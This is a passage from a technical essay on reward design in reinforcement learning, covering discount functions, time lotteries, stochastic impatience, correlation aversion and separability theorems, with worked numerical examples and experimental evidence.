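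The two formulations agree only on averages. With a reward of 1 per step, the discounted total is always 10. With a hazard instead, the total still averages 10, but a tenth of runs earn only 1 and about an eighth earn more than 20. A designer who cares about the spread of returns has to decide which formulation matches the real situation.

### When nobody knows the hazard

Suppose the hazard is either 10% or 50%, each with probability one half, and stays the same throughout a run. The chance of surviving a delay of $t$ steps is then

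$$D(t) = \tfrac12\, 0.9^t + \tfrac12\, 0.5^t.$$

This gives 0.70 for one step, 0.53 for two and 0.427 for three. The implied factor is 0.70 for the first step, 0.53/0.70 = 0.757 for the second and 0.427/0.53 = 0.806 for the third. By the eleventh it is almost 0.9. No constant factor produces these numbers, because a mixture of two different exponentials is not an exponential.

The factor rises because surviving a step is evidence that the hazard is the lower one. After surviving one step, an agent should raise its probability for the lower hazard from 0.5 to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5) = 0.643, which makes its chance of surviving the next step 0.757. The designer can represent the rising factor with an additive reward by including the number of steps survived in the state.

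Such an agent sticks to its plans, though its choices may seem inconsistent. Offered 6 now or 8 one step later, it takes the 6, since 0.7 × 8 = 5.6. Offered the same choice with both dates ten steps later, it prefers the 8. It will still prefer the 8 when the time comes, because by then it will have survived ten steps and will be nearly certain of the lower hazard.

A group that averages its members' discounted utilities gets the same curve, but without the same justification, because its members learn nothing as time passes. *Monotone Additive Statistics* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2021) notes that such averaging is known to cause *present bias*, which is extra impatience about immediate delays. If the group returns to equal weights each day, it will plan to wait and then take the 6.

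### Gambles over dates

With a constant factor of 0.9, a prize of 1 after a delay of 10 steps is worth $0.9^{10} = 0.349$. An even gamble between delays of 1 step and 19 steps has the same average delay, but is worth

$$\tfrac12(0.9^{1} + 0.9^{19}) = \tfrac12(0.900 + 0.135) = 0.518.$$

So the gamble is clearly better. It is worth as much as a reward that is certain to arrive after about 6.3 steps. Even if the late reward never arrived, the gamble would be worth 0.45 and would still be the better choice.

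Economists call a gamble like this, with a fixed prize and a random date, a *time lottery*. *Risk Preferences in Time Lotteries* (2021) compares each lottery with getting the same prize for sure on the lottery's expected date. Someone who always prefers the lottery is risk seeking over time lotteries, and someone who always prefers the fixed date is risk averse.

Discounting implies risk seeking because each further step of delay reduces the prize's value by less than the one before. Moving the prize from step 10 to step 1 gains 0.551, while moving it to step 19 loses only 0.214. The gamble's advantage over a certain delay of 10 steps shrinks quickly as the two possible delays get closer together, and is only 0.002 when they are 9 and 11 steps.

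Whether this preference is a fault depends on what the discount represents. If it represents a 10% hazard at each time step, the agent has a 51.8% chance of receiving the prize with the gamble and a 34.9% chance without it, so preferring the gamble is plainly right. *An anticipated surprise-hazard framework for risky intertemporal choices* (2025) proves that its model with a constant hazard favours random dates for a similar reason. But if the designer chose 0.9 because sooner is better, or because the training algorithm needed a factor below 1, they introduced the preference for gambles without noticing.

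Many people are not risk seeking about delays. DeJarnette, Dillenberger and colleagues (2020), in *Time Lotteries and Stochastic Impatience*, ran an experiment with real incentives in which almost all subjects violated risk seeking at least some of the time. This is weak evidence on its own, because anyone who answers enough questions may slip once. *Risk and Intertemporal Preferences over Time Lotteries* (Pan, 2022) provides stronger evidence, because most of its 196 subjects chose the certain date in most of the questions. Earlier surveys that Pan reviews are mixed. The 146 business managers in Onay and Öncüler (2007) tended to prefer the certain date, but most of the business owners and managers in Chesson and Viscusi (2003) took the gamble.

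Some of this caution may have practical causes. For example, a customer who knows that a parcel will arrive on the tenth can arrange to be at home. If the concern is missed deliveries, the designer can give them a negative reward and leave the discount unchanged.

### Why changing the discount function is not enough

A designer could try replacing $0.9^t$ with some other decreasing function $D(t)$. In the *Supplement to "Time Lotteries and Stochastic Impatience"* (2020), DeJarnette and colleagues prove that a person who maximises the expected value of $D(t)u(x)$, for a prize $x$ at date $t$, is risk seeking over dates exactly when $D$ is convex. To be risk averse at every date, the person would need a concave $D$, whose decline never slows down. Over an infinite horizon, such a function would eventually fall below 0, which a discount can't do. Even if each certain date is compared only to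 gambles that pay one step earlier or later, the person can be risk averse at only finitely many dates.

The proof depends on the infinite horizon. If the prize is worthless after 20 steps, a designer can use the discount $D(t) = 1 - (t/20)^2$. A guaranteed delay of 10 steps is then worth 0.75, and the gamble is worth 0.548. If the state includes a clock, this is an ordinary additive reward, given on arrival. Robot tasks often have deadlines, so the theorem is less of an obstacle in reinforcement learning than it may appear.

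The harder problem is a second property, *stochastic impatience*. Suppose a coin decides when someone is paid, and compare two arrangements:

- heads pays 20 now, and tails pays 10 one step later
- heads pays 10 now, and tails pays 20 one step later

Stochastic impatience means preferring the first option, which pairs the larger prize with the earlier date. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first option is worth (20 + 0.9 × 10)/2 = 14.5 and the second (10 + 0.9 × 20)/2 = 14. Dillenberger, Gottlieb and Ortoleva (2025) show in *Stochastic impatience and the separation of time and risk preferences* that, for expected discounted utility, stochastic impatience holds exactly when the discount function never increases. They motivate the property by splitting each option into 10 at a random date and an extra 10, which an impatient person would rather get at the early date.

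DeJarnette and colleagues prove that, in a very broad class of models, even one violation of risk seeking over time lotteries implies a violation of stochastic impatience. To see why, suppose the large prize is 1, the small prize is $0.9^9 = 0.387$, and the person discounts guaranteed prizes by a factor of 0.9 per step. Then the small prize after any delay is as good as the large prize nine steps later.

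1. By stochastic impatience, an even chance of the large prize at step 1 or the small prize at step 10 is at least as good as an even chance of the small prize at step 1 or the large prize at step 10.
2. The small prize at step 10 is as good as the large prize at step 19. By independence, the first gamble is as good as an even chance of the large prize at step 1 or step 19.
3. The small prize at step 1 is as good as the large prize at step 10, so the second gamble is as good as the large prize at step 10 for certain.
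4. The gamble on steps 1 and 19 is therefore at least as good as a certain step 10.

Anyone who wants to prefer the certain date has to reject something in this argument.

### What one can give up

| What the person gives up | Value of a prize | Certain delay of 10 | Delay of 1 or 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Mean of $0.9^t$ | 0.349 | 0.518 |
| Stochastic impatience | Mean of $-1/0.9^t$ | −2.87 | −4.26 |
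| Independence across steps | Each step's risk first, then the discounted sum | 0.349 | 0.259 |
| Constant impatience | Mean of $1 - (t/20)^2$, up to step 20 | 0.75 | 0.548 |

DeJarnette and colleagues propose a formula that applies a further function to the discounted value before averaging, and the second row is an instance of it. If the function is concave enough, the person prefers the certain date. The same concavity makes the person prefer to pair the large prize with the late date, which violates stochastic impatience.

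This violation isn't obviously unreasonable. The extra 10 comes with either a lucky date or an unlucky one, and a cautious person may prefer to get it with the unlucky date, as compensation. This preference for good and bad outcomes that offset each other is called correlation aversion, and it also explained the choice between the two coin grids.

Dillenberger and colleagues find the same conflict in a formula by Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin that economists use to separate attitudes to risk from willingness to move consumption between dates. With parameters from several well-known finance papers, the formula ranks an even chance of a permanent 10% rise in consumption today or a 20% rise next year above an even chance of 20% today or 10% next year. Dillenberger and colleagues suggest that some of the caution in financial data may come from ambiguity, wrong beliefs or inertia, in which case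 economists could assume less risk aversion. They also cite an experiment by Lanier and colleagues that found evidence for stochastic impatience.

The model in the third row keeps stochastic impatience but drops independence between steps. For each step, the person finds the certain prize that is as good as the gamble at that step, then discounts these prizes and adds them up. If an even chance of 1 is as good as a certain 0.25, the gamble is worth 0.25 × (0.900 + 0.135) = 0.259. Dillenberger and colleagues note that others have raised concerns about the model's dynamic consistency. A designer who wants to use the Bellman equation should probably avoid this model.

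The last row uses a loophole that Pan explores. Steps 2 and 3 of the argument both assumed that delaying a prize by nine steps leaves it worth the same fraction of its value, whatever the starting date. If people become more impatient about later delays, the small prize at step 10 might be as good as the large prize at step 14. The argument then shows only that a gamble between steps 1 and 14 is better than step 10 for certain, which a cautious person can accept. Pan calls this growing impatience *future bias* and proves that it can reconcile stochastic impatience with risk aversion over all dates, even without a deadline, although doing so requires applying a further function to the discounted value.

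The evidence on future bias is also mixed. Pan cites a 2011 study by Takeuchi in which most subjects showed it, but also cites older experiments that found the opposite. The last row has a practical advantage for a designer because it changes only the reward schedule and keeps both sums.

Mu and colleagues instead keep the standard formula for certain dates but convert each random date into an equivalent certain delay before discounting. Their main axiom is that adding the same independent delay to two options never changes which is better. This implies that the equivalent delay is a weighted average of the certain delays that expected discounters with various rates, possibly negative, would accept in place of the random one. A negative rate gives more weight to late dates and so produces risk aversion. If more than one rate gets weight, the ranking violates the independence axiom.

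### Objectives with different discounts

The company example showed that adding objectives with different discounts can reverse a preference when the options are delayed. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* describes a procrastinator who can work or play each day. Play has a reward of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.5, while work has a reward of 0.3 and a discount factor of 0.9. The procrastinator adds the two discounted totals.

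| Plan | Play | Work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. If the procrastinator repeats the calculation tomorrow, the best plan will again be to play for one day. Repeating it every day means playing forever, which is the worst plan in the table.

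The paper proves that this is unavoidable in general. Its axioms are the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, dynamic consistency and *Pareto indifference*, which requires two options to rank equally overall whenever they rank equally on every separate objective. By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, the combined value must then be a weighted sum, $w_1V_1 + w_2V_2$. If everything is delayed by one step with no reward, the separate discounts give $w_1\gamma_1V_1 + w_2\gamma_2V_2$, but a single Markov reward with factor $\gamma$ gives $\gamma(w_1V_1 + w_2V_2)$. If $V_1$ and $V_2$ can vary independently, the two expressions always agree only when $\gamma_1 = \gamma_2 = \gamma$.

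The fix is to multiply each objective's weight by its own discount after every step and store the result in the state. After one day, the procrastinator's weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Working forever is now worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, and playing once more before working is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.68, so the procrastinator keeps to the plan. The state needs only one extra number per objective, rather than a record of the whole past. The arithmetic is the same for an agent unsure about its hazard, except that its weights are probabilities.

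With this repair, play has only about 0.3% of its original weight relative to work after ten days, so the first day's preferences effectively determine all later choices. Pitis considers averaging over the days instead, which makes always working the best plan. But that plan leaves out the first day of play, which would make today's planner better off without making anyone worse off. Pitis compromises by letting the stored weights drift back towards their starting values, which gives up a little consistency so that later preferences count too.

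A designer should therefore use the same discount for every objective unless there is a reason for them to differ. If there is, the designer should check whether that reason is a hazard. In the company example, suppose the customer's factor of 0.5 is the chance that the customer will still be there tomorrow. The company can then wait until tomorrow and choose Y (worth 4) if the customer has stayed and X (worth 3) otherwise. That plan is worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 3 = 3.5, more than committing to either option now. Once the state includes whether the customer is present, both objectives can use a plain sum, and choosing Y tomorrow is no longer a change of mind.

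## Testing for interactions between time and risk

A discount controls how much each step counts, but it cannot make an additive reward depend on whether good outcomes at different steps occur in the same run or in different runs. A designer can test whether a goal depends on this by comparing two lotteries, each decided by one fair coin toss.

| Lottery | Heads | Tails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
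| A | 10, then 10 | 0, then 0 | 20 or 0 |
| B | 10, then 0 | 0, then 10 | 10 |

Lottery A pays 10 at both steps or 0 at both. Lottery B pays 10 at exactly one step. In both lotteries, each step has an even chance of 10 or 0.

Every expected sum of per-step utilities ranks A and B equal. Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be any utilities for the rewards at the two steps. They may differ from each other, and they may include a discount. Then

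$$\begin{aligned}
\text{A:}\quad & \tfrac12\big[u_1(10)+u_2(10)\big]+\tfrac12\big[u_1(0)+u_2(0)\big],\\
\text{B:}\quad & \tfrac12\big[u_1(10)+u_2(0)\big]+\tfrac12\big[u_1(0)+u_2(10)\big].
\end{aligned}$$

Both lines contain the same four terms, each multiplied by one half, so they are equal. The same holds for any number of steps, because the mean utility at each step depends only on the odds at that step.

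If we score each run by the square root of its total, A is worth ½√20 + ½√0 = 2.24 and B is worth √10 = 3.16. B is therefore better, and no per-step utilities can reproduce that preference.

Preferring B is an example of correlation aversion. *Multiattribute Utility Theory, Intertemporal Utility and Correlation Aversion* (Andersen, Harrison and colleagues, 2016) defines the term for any pair of dates with a better and a worse outcome at each. A *correlation-loving* person prefers A, which is sometimes the sensible choice. For example, if a vaccine works only after two doses, A protects the patient half the time and B never does.

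The difference grows with the length of the run. Sargent and Stachurski imagine an employer offering a new worker two contracts. Under the first, a coin flip on the first day fixes the worker's pay at $10,000 or $1 a day for life. Under the second, a new flip each day sets that day's pay. Over the first 20 days, the first contract pays $200,000 or $20, while the second pays between about $60,000 and $140,000 in 96% of cases. Any additive utility ranks the two contracts equal. It would also rank a robot built with a 50% chance of a permanently faulty sensor equal to one whose sensor fails at random on half of its days.

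### Caution within a step

An additive reward can still make an agent cautious about risk at a single step. If the designer replaces each reward $x$ with $\sqrt{x}$, an even chance of 10 or 0 has an expected utility of 1.58, the same as a certain 2.5, so the agent will prefer any certain reward above 2.5 to the gamble. But A and B still tie, each with a total expected utility of 3.16.

Using this kind of utility to prevent disastrous runs can backfire. A guaranteed 3 at each step has a utility of 2 × 1.73 = 3.46, so the agent prefers it to B, even though B always totals 10 and the guaranteed payments total only 6. If the rewards are money paid into one account, the agent has given up 4 without avoiding any risk to the total.

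A curved per-step utility controls both the agent's attitude to risk and its willingness to move reward between steps. With a square-root utility, an even chance of 10 or 0 is as good as a certain 2.5 because ½√10 + ½√0 = √2.5. Doubling both sides gives √10 + √0 = 2√2.5, so a designer who wants that indifference must also accept that 10 at one step and 0 at another is as good as 2.5 at both.

Economists usually discuss this with the utility $u(x) = x^{1-r}/(1-r)$, where $r$ measures risk aversion. The *elasticity of intertemporal substitution* measures how readily someone moves reward between dates. It is the percentage by which the ratio of later to earlier reward rises when later reward becomes 1% cheaper. In an additive model it equals $1/r$. Someone with $r = 10$ would accept 10.8 at both dates in place of 10 at one and 20 at the other, and would also accept a certain 10.8 in place of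 an even chance of 10 or 20. Andersen and colleagues note that this has been a problem for economists explaining savings, because an additive model has to assume implausibly high risk aversion to account for people's apparent reluctance to shift consumption between dates.

### Richard's measure of the interaction

The general theory of this preference is older than its use in economics experiments. Richard (1975), in *Multivariate Risk Aversion, Utility Independence and Separable Utility Functions*, defined a kind of risk aversion that exists only when utility has several attributes, such as the rewards at two steps. Write $U(x, y)$ for the utility of getting $x$ and then $y$. Preferring B to A means that

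$$U(10,10) - U(0,10) \;<\; U(10,0) - U(0,0).$$

The 10 at the first step adds less to $U$ when the second step also pays 10. If $U$ is smooth, the same is true for all amounts whenever the cross-derivative $\partial^2 U/\partial x\,\partial y$ is negative. The cross-derivative is zero when $U$ is a sum across the two steps.

Richard compared three separable forms of utility and showed that only the "negative multiplicative" one has this kind of risk aversion. We can write all three as

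$$U(x,y) = f(x) + g(y) + k\,f(x)\,g(y),$$

where $k$ is zero for the additive form and positive or negative for the other two. Suppose a reward of 10 has a value of 1 at either step, a reward of 0 has a value of 0, and $k = -0.5$. Then A is worth ½ × 1.5 = 0.75 and B is worth 1.

Rearranging the formula gives $f(x) + [1 + k f(x)]\,g(y)$, which has the reward-and-multiplier form from the ladder of axioms. The multiplier is 0.5 after a reward of 10 and 1 after a reward of 0, so this utility is memoryless, like the cautious person's utility in the coin example.

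Correlation aversion also breaks the tie between risk and substitution. Andersen and colleagues use an equation from the economist Antoine Bommier which, for equal rewards $x$ at two dates and no discounting, simplifies to

$$\text{relative risk aversion} = \frac{1}{\sigma} + \rho\,x, \qquad \rho = -\frac{2\,U_{xy}}{U_x + U_y}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution, subscripts are derivatives, and $\rho$ measures correlation aversion. In an additive model $\rho$ is zero, so risk aversion must equal $1/\sigma$. For the square root of the total, $1/\sigma$ is zero because it doesn't matter which step the reward comes in. All of the risk aversion then comes from $\rho$.

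### The crosscutting separability theorem

One might hope to defend the double sum by arguing that each scenario can be judged separately and so can each step, without assuming anything about sums. The *crosscutting separability theorem* shows that those two claims are already enough to make the whole grid additive. It comes from work by the economist William Gorman, and John Broome uses it in the book *Weighing Goods*. Mongin and Pivato (2015), in *Ranking multidimensional alternatives and uncertain prospects*, prove an especially general version. They apply it to goods at different dates and to people in different states of the world, but it holds for any grid of numbers. For scenarios and steps, the conditions are:

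1. Each scenario has its own ranking of trajectories. If two policies differ only in that scenario, this ranking decides between them.
2. Each step has its own ranking of the gambles at that step. If two policies differ only at that step, this ranking decides between them.
3. Raising one reward and leaving the others alone is always an improvement.
4. Preferences are continuous.

There must be at least two scenarios and two steps, and the possible grids must form an open, connected set. The set must also stay connected if we hold one cell fixed, or keep only the grids that are exactly as good as some given grid. Under these conditions, the value of a policy is

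$$\sum_\omega \sum_t u_{\omega,t}(x_{\omega,t}),$$

with a separate utility for each cell. If all scenarios also allow the same trajectories and rank them the same way, then $u_{\omega,t} = p(\omega)\,u_t$ for some positive weights $p(\omega)$ that add up to 1. That is an expected sum of per-step utilities.

A grid of two scenarios and two steps shows how this works. Call the rewards $a$ and $b$ on heads, and $c$ and $d$ on tails, and ask how much extra $b$ makes up for a small loss of $c$. We can find this exchange rate by going through $a$. By condition 1, the rate between $a$ and $b$ depends only on the heads row. By condition 2, the rate between $a$ and $c$ depends only on the first column. Multiplying them gives the rate between $b$ and $c$, so $d$ cannot affect it. Going through $d$ instead shows that $a$ cannot affect it either. The rate between any two cells therefore depends only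 on those two cells, and preferences with this property have an additive representation. (This argument assumes smooth utilities. Mongin and Pivato's proof does not. It uses Gorman's results on overlapping groups to show that every group of cells is separable, and then applies Debreu's theorem.)

Broome (2017), in *The Separability Theorems*, warns that the published proofs depend on an assumption that may be objectionable in some contexts. Debreu and Gorman assumed that every combination of cell values is possible. Mongin and Pivato drop that assumption, but their theorem still requires quantities that vary continuously, so it doesn't directly cover the runs of a maze, and neither does the earlier extension of Debreu's theorem.

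Condition 1 is weaker than the independence axiom. Mongin and Pivato point out that nearly every theory of choice under uncertainty satisfies condition 1, including many that reject expected utility. So a designer can't avoid the conclusion by keeping condition 2 and choosing a more permissive theory of risk. Mongin and Pivato describe their results as a characterisation or an impossibility theorem, depending on one's view of the additive form.

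Suppose the first step pays 10 on heads and 0 on tails, and the designer can choose which side of the coin pays 10 at the second step. Choosing heads gives lottery A, and choosing tails gives lottery B. A correlation-averse designer chooses tails, but would choose heads if the first step had paid on tails. The ranking of gambles at the second step therefore depends on the first step, which violates condition 2. Condition 1 still holds, because the square root of the total ranks the trajectories in each scenario regardless of the other scenarios. Someone who prefers B can therefore keep the average over scenarios and reject only the claim that each step's risks can be judged separately.

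Memorylessness doesn't imply that claim. Once the coin has landed and the first step is over, the correlation-averse designer prefers 10 to 0 whatever came before. But Condition 2 concerns gambles before the coin lands, when "10 on heads" may also mean "10 in the run where the first step went well".

Broome's *The value of living longer* gives an example with the same structure. Two imaginary populations each have exactly two people alive at every moment, and everyone is equally well off, but people in one population live twice as long. The populations look the same at any moment, so they would be equally good if moments could be judged separately. Broome rejects this conclusion because longer lives seem better. The example concerns well-being rather than risk, but scenarios can take the place of people. Lotteries A and B also look the same at each step, and they differ only in how the outcomes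 at different steps combine into whole runs.

An argument can also assume condition 2 through a definition, without stating it. Broome's *Bernoulli, Harsanyi and the Principle of Temporal Good* (1992) extended an argument of John Harsanyi's from people to times. Schwarz (2022), in *Harsanyi's trick*, criticises Harsanyi's original argument with an example about holidays. Suppose the value of a holiday depends only on how far away and how long it is, the value of a lottery over holidays is its expected value, and the distance and length of a lottery are defined as the averages over its possible holidays. These assumptions make value a linear function of distance and length, so nobody could value extra length more on a distant holiday than on a nearby one.

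An engineer who judges policies by a chart of the average reward at each step makes the same mistake. Both lotteries produce a chart with 5 at each step, and so does a certain 5 at each step. If the value of a policy depends only on the chart and is also the expected value of some score $U$ for whole runs, then

$$U(5,5) = \tfrac12 U(10,10) + \tfrac12 U(0,0) = \tfrac12 U(10,0) + \tfrac12 U(0,10).$$

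The first equality rules out caution about the total, and the two together rule out any preference between A and B.

### The order of evaluation and the date of the news

*Decision Making Under Multidimensional Risk* (Ke and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes three orders for combining rewards across time steps and chance outcomes. The first combines the steps of each run and then averages over the runs. The second evaluates the risk at each step and then combines the steps. The third works backwards from the end, combining each reward with the value of the risk still to come. The table below uses a square-root utility for risk and adds rewards over time. Each entry is the certain total that is as good as the gamble.

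| Arrangement | Each run first | Each step first | Backwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| A separate coin for each step, tossed just before it | 7.29 | 5 | 6.55 |
| The same two coins, both tossed before the first step | 7.29 | 5 | 7.29 |

Evaluating each step first makes the correlation between steps irrelevant, as in the third row of the earlier table on what a person can give up. It also values B, which always totals 10, at only 5. This order makes more sense when every scenario in the average actually happens. For example, a utility company with thousands of independent wind turbines may want every day's average output to be high, no matter which turbines do well that day.

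The backward calculation gives different values to the last two arrangements, even though the odds of every trajectory are the same. If the second coin hasn't landed after the first step, its reward is worth the same as a certain 2.5. The run is then worth 12.5 if the first step gives a reward of 10, and 2.5 if it gives nothing. The mean of the two square roots is 2.56, which corresponds to a certain 6.55. If both coins land at the start, the totals are 20, 10 and 0 with probabilities of ¼, ½ and ¼, and the gamble is worth the same as a certain 7.29.

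David Kreps and Evan Porteus introduced preferences of this kind in 1978. In the notation of Stanca (2023), in *Recursive Preferences, Correlation Aversion, and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, their value is

$$V_t = u(c_t) + \beta\,\phi^{-1}\!\big(\mathbb{E}[\phi(V_{t+1})]\big).$$

Here $c_t$ is consumption at date $t$, $u$ controls substitution over time, $\beta$ is the discount factor, and $\phi$ controls attitudes to risk. The table uses $u(c) = c$, $\beta = 1$ and $\phi(v) = \sqrt{v}$. If $\phi$ is linear, the formula becomes the ordinary Bellman equation for a fixed policy, and the date of the news no longer matters.

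The best-known special case is the formula by Epstein and Zin that the discussion of stochastic impatience mentioned. Sargent and Stachurski write it as

$$V_t = \Big\{(1-\beta)\,c_t^{\alpha} + \beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[V_{t+1}^{\gamma}]\big)^{\alpha/\gamma}\Big\}^{1/\alpha}.$$

The elasticity of substitution is $1/(1-\alpha)$ and risk aversion is $1-\gamma$, so economists can set them separately. If $\alpha = \gamma$, raising both sides to the power $\alpha$ gives an ordinary discounted sum, and a single parameter again determines both risk aversion and substitution. If risk aversion is higher than the reluctance to substitute, so that $\gamma < \alpha$, the formula describes someone who prefers to learn outcomes early.

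A and B make a clean test because one coin toss settles everything before the first step in both. The two employment contracts don't, because the single flip is riskier but also tells the worker immediately what every future day will bring. In Stanca's paper on this conflict, a correlation-averse person prefers a new coin each period to one coin that fixes every period, even though the single coin gives more information. With the square root, the new coins score 6.55 and the single coin scores 5.

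Stanca proves that people prefer early news at every discount factor if and only if the relative risk aversion of $\phi$ never falls as the amounts at stake rise. This condition limits how much someone will pay for early news. The square root meets it because its relative risk aversion is constant, and Epstein–Zin preferences meet it too. Stanca also calculates what share of their wealth people would give up to make changes in consumption independent over time. With parameters that are standard in finance, this share is unreasonably high.

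Building in a preference for early news seems a mistake for most machines. If a robot can use the news to plan, the ordinary Bellman equation already counts the benefit of the better actions it will choose. The extra 0.74 in the table is for news that the robot cannot use. *A Theory of Choice Bracketing Under Risk* (Zhang, 2021) proposes a way to avoid this preference. For each possible outcome today, the calculation replaces tomorrow's remaining risk with an equally good certain amount, then averages over today's outcomes. It uses the odds of tomorrow's outcomes given today's, regardless of when anyone learns them. With the square root, it values both two-coin arrangements at 6.55 and still ranks B above A.

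### What people choose

Andersen and colleagues tested correlation aversion in autumn 2009 with a representative sample of 413 Danish adults. They needed three kinds of choice to separate it from other motives. Lotteries that paid out the same day measured ordinary risk aversion, and choices between smaller early payments and larger late ones measured discounting. In the new task, participants made 40 choices between two lotteries over payments on two dates, two weeks to a year apart. One lottery, like B, paid a large amount on one date and a small amount on the other. The other, like A, paid the large amount on both dates or the small amount on both. The payments were real and ranged from 50 to 4,500 kroner.

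Both lotteries gave the same probability $p$ of a large first payment, and $p$ rose from 0.1 to 1 over each set of ten choices. The second payment was large with probability $p$ in the lottery like A and $1-p$ in the one like B. A person with an additive utility should switch to the lottery like A as soon as $p$ passes 0.5, regardless of their discount rate or how risk-averse they are within a step, while a correlation-averse person should switch at a higher $p$.

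The statistical model adds each person's discounted utilities into a total $S$, then averages $S^{1-\eta}/(1-\eta)$ over the possible outcomes. The additive model is the special case $\eta = 0$. Andersen and colleagues estimated $\eta$ at 0.32, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.23 to 0.40. They estimated risk aversion within a date, $r$, at 0.35 and the discount rate at 11.4% a year. With these estimates, and ignoring discounting, the switching point for prizes of 3,850 and 100 kroner is a probability of about 0.58.

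Correlation aversion considerably lowers the value of a risky income. An even chance of 3,850 kroner on both dates or 100 kroner on both pays 3,950 kroner in total on average. According to the estimates, the average participant would give up 1,522 kroner of that to receive a certain, equal payment on each date. With the same $r$ but no correlation aversion, the participant would give up 910 kroner.

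When Andersen and colleagues fixed $\eta$ at 0, the model fitted much worse. The estimate of $r$ rose to 0.55 and the discount rate fell to 7.7%. An analyst who fits an additive model to choices like these will therefore mistake some of the correlation aversion for risk aversion within a step, and will also misestimate the discount rate.

The result held under several changes to the model. Using two other kinds of discounting hardly changed the estimates, and allowing for people distorting probabilities raised $\eta$ to 0.47. Replacing the power function with a more flexible curve still produced correlation aversion, but the estimated discount rate dropped to 1.3%. The effect's direction seems secure for this sample, but its size depends on the formula used. Women and younger participants were more correlation averse, and roughly 5% of the sample were neutral or correlation loving.

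A more serious limitation is that the participants received money. Anyone who can save or borrow freely can pool the two payments and care only about the total. If they are risk-averse about that total, they will make the same choices as a correlation-averse person. Andersen and colleagues assume that participants could not move money between dates so easily. If they could, the experiment is weaker evidence about how people value good and bad periods of life, although it is still evidence against adding up a separate utility for each payment.

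Other experiments partly avoid this problem by using different goods instead of different dates. In a 1980 study, Detlof von Winterfeldt offered 18 people lotteries over gasoline and ground beef, and all but two showed this kind of risk aversion. Two other early studies with hypothetical choices had conflicting results. Gangadharan, Harrison and Leroux (2015) found that private donors were correlation averse about water and sanitation projects in developing countries. Stanca also cites an experiment by Miao and Zhong (2015) as evidence that people prefer good and bad outcomes at different dates to offset each other.

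People who fail to notice correlation could appear indifferent to it. Zhang reviews experiments in which people ignored the correlation between investments or between school admissions. Someone who evaluates one step at a time will see no difference between A and B, because they differ only over whole runs. The designer should therefore show whole runs side by side and mention the totals when asking people to compare A and B.

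### Whether a machine should share the preference

Even if most people prefer B, a designer may not want to copy that preference. People may prefer B because lasting bad luck is upsetting, and a warehouse robot has no such feelings. A correlation-averse objective is also harder to optimise. Zhang cites a result by Camara (2021) that maximising expected utility over decisions with many dimensions is computationally tractable only if the utility function meets a condition only slightly weaker than additivity.

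But preferring B is compatible with all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, as the coin example showed, so it is not an error in the way that the Allais pattern arguably is. The robot's lack of feelings is also irrelevant if the preference belongs to the people who live with the results. Andersen and colleagues give the example of temporary poverty. How bad it is for a household to fall below the poverty line may reasonably depend on whether the bad years are consecutive, and adding up a fixed score for each year would not account for this.

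The choice between A and B can depend on whether anyone bears the consequences of a whole run. If a company has 1,000 robots that each face lottery A independently, the total averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of only 316. B would give exactly 10,000, so a company that cares about the total has little reason to prefer it. If a single software fault decides the outcome for all the robots, A gives a total of either 20,000 or 0, and the company has good reason to prefer B. A patient who depends on one care robot bears the consequences of its whole run, even if the manufacturer has thousands of other machines.

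Another reply is that an additive reward can represent the preference if we describe the outcomes properly. Suppose that 10 stands for a meal and 0 for a missed one, and that a second missed meal in a row is much worse than the first. Going hungry after a missed meal and going hungry after a full one are then different outcomes at the second step. Only A gives any chance of the first, so A and B no longer have the same odds at that step, and an additive reward can rank B above A.

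This is a good reply when the extra harm really occurs at the second step, as it does with hunger. Mongin and Pivato note that redescribing attributes can sometimes make them independent. But this redescription has the same limit as redescribing the Allais outcomes to include regret. As Schwarz notes, anyone can make value additive by treating the complete outcome as the only thing that has value, so the real constraint is separability.

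Broome calls the general strategy *dispersing* a value and argues that each use of it needs a justification. One can always divide the value of a long life arbitrarily among its moments, but only after working out what the whole life is worth, so an arbitrary division can't help determine that worth.

Broome's objection has less force in reinforcement learning. A designer may already know how to score whole runs, for instance by the square root of the total, and only need rewards for training. The designer can then add a running total to the state and divide the score among the steps, which is useful even if the division is arbitrary. But under the original reward, an agent whose state leaves out the hunger or the running total still treats A and B as equal, so a designer who prefers B has to change the state or the objective.

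## Putting risk attitudes back into a sum

A designer who prefers lottery B, which always totals 10, might look for new step rewards that make the agent cautious about the total. The new return could be the square root of the old one, for instance. Skalse and Abate prove that this is impossible in the standard setting. Take two Markov rewards with the same constant discount factor of at least 0.5. If they rank all infinite trajectories in the same order, their returns satisfy

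$$G_1 = a + b\,G_2, \qquad b > 0.$$

The two rewards then differ only in their zero point and unit, so they also rank all gambles the same way. This rules out the exponential, power, logarithmic and quadratic utilities that economists normally use to model risk aversion.

For example, suppose three kinds of step give rewards of 0, 2 and 10, and the discount factor is 0.5. Taking the 2 forever gives a return of 4, and so does taking the 10 at steps 3, 4, 7, 8, 11, 12 and so on, with 0 at every other step. A new reward that keeps the ranking must keep this tie. In the mixed run, the steps with reward 10 have a fifth of the total discounted weight, so the new middle reward must lie a fifth of the way from the lowest new reward to the highest, as 2 does between 0 and 10. When the discount factor is at least 0.5, repeating any step forever ties with some mixture of the best and worst steps, so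 once the designer has chosen the best and worst rewards, the ties fix all the others.

Skalse and Abate leave open whether the theorem needs the limit of 0.5, but it does need some limit. With a discount factor of 0.1 and rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, the first step at which two runs differ decides which is better, because all later steps together can make a difference of at most about 0.11. Raising the middle reward to 0.6 keeps the ranking but changes how a run with that reward compares with gambles between runs with the other two. Discount factors used in practice are usually 0.9 or more, so the exact limit hardly matters.

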